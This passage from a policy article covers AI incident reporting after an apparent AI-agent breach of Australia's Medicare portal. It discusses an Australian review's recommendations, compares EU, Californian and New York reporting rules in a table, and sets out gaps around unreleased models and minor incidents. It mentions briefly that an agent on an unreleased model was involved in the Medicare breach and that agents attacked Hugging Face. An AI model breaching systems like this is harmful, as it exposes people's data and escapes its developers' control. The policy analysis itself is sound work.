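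On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, though he did not publish its findings. One recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm that they did not take reasonable steps to stop. A court would ask whether the developer had been careful enough, which is much closer to the question a safety inspector asks about a tank, and would not have to find intent in either the model or its developer.

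Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes recommendations that only ask departments to consider a criminal offence for AI companies, although HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports the offence as settled. The government has committed more firmly to a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments of models, and the regulator would handle enforcement. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027.

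### Gaps and double duties

Applying other places' reporting rules to the Medicare agent shows how much they leave out.

| Rule | First report due | Goes to | Would it have covered the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | National market surveillance authority | No, it was not a high-risk system on sale |
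| EU code of practice (models with systemic risk) | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Possibly, for a breach in Europe |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | Response teams and ENISA | No, the flaw was not in an OpenAI product |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Probably not, as nobody was hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not, for the same reason |

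The first gap exists because duties under product law mostly begin when a product goes on sale. The agent in the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model, as did most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Its drafters wanted stricter treatment for models with systemic risk, so Article 55 may reach some internal models, but nobody has yet tested how far.

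A second gap concerns severity. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and a rule triggered only by deaths or injuries will miss nearly every such case. Regulators could learn from minor cases with the least harm, as aviation does from near misses. The Australian review recommends that the government explore ways to encourage reports of near misses too.

In other cases, one event triggers several reporting duties. Suppose that in 2028 an intruder uses a flaw in an AI system to cut off a European city's water. The utility has to tell the national cybersecurity authorities under the EU's rules for essential services. The system's maker has 24 hours to send an early warning under the CRA and two days to report to a market surveillance authority under Article 73. If personal data leaked, the data protection authority needs a report as well. Each report requires different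 information, and the staff who write them are also trying to restore the water.

EU law has removed some of the duplication. An AI system that meets the CRA's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and one authority supervises compliance with both laws for high-risk systems. Reports under the two laws remain separate.

Australia could avoid this by designing its rules together, but it must decide whether developers should report to the regulator that can fine them. Aviation settled a similar question in 1976, and pilots report to NASA because it cannot punish them. The review suggests protecting companies that report promptly, on the model of existing limits on how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. If Australian developers have to report to the regulator that can fine them, they may wait until they know more, as OpenAI did in August.
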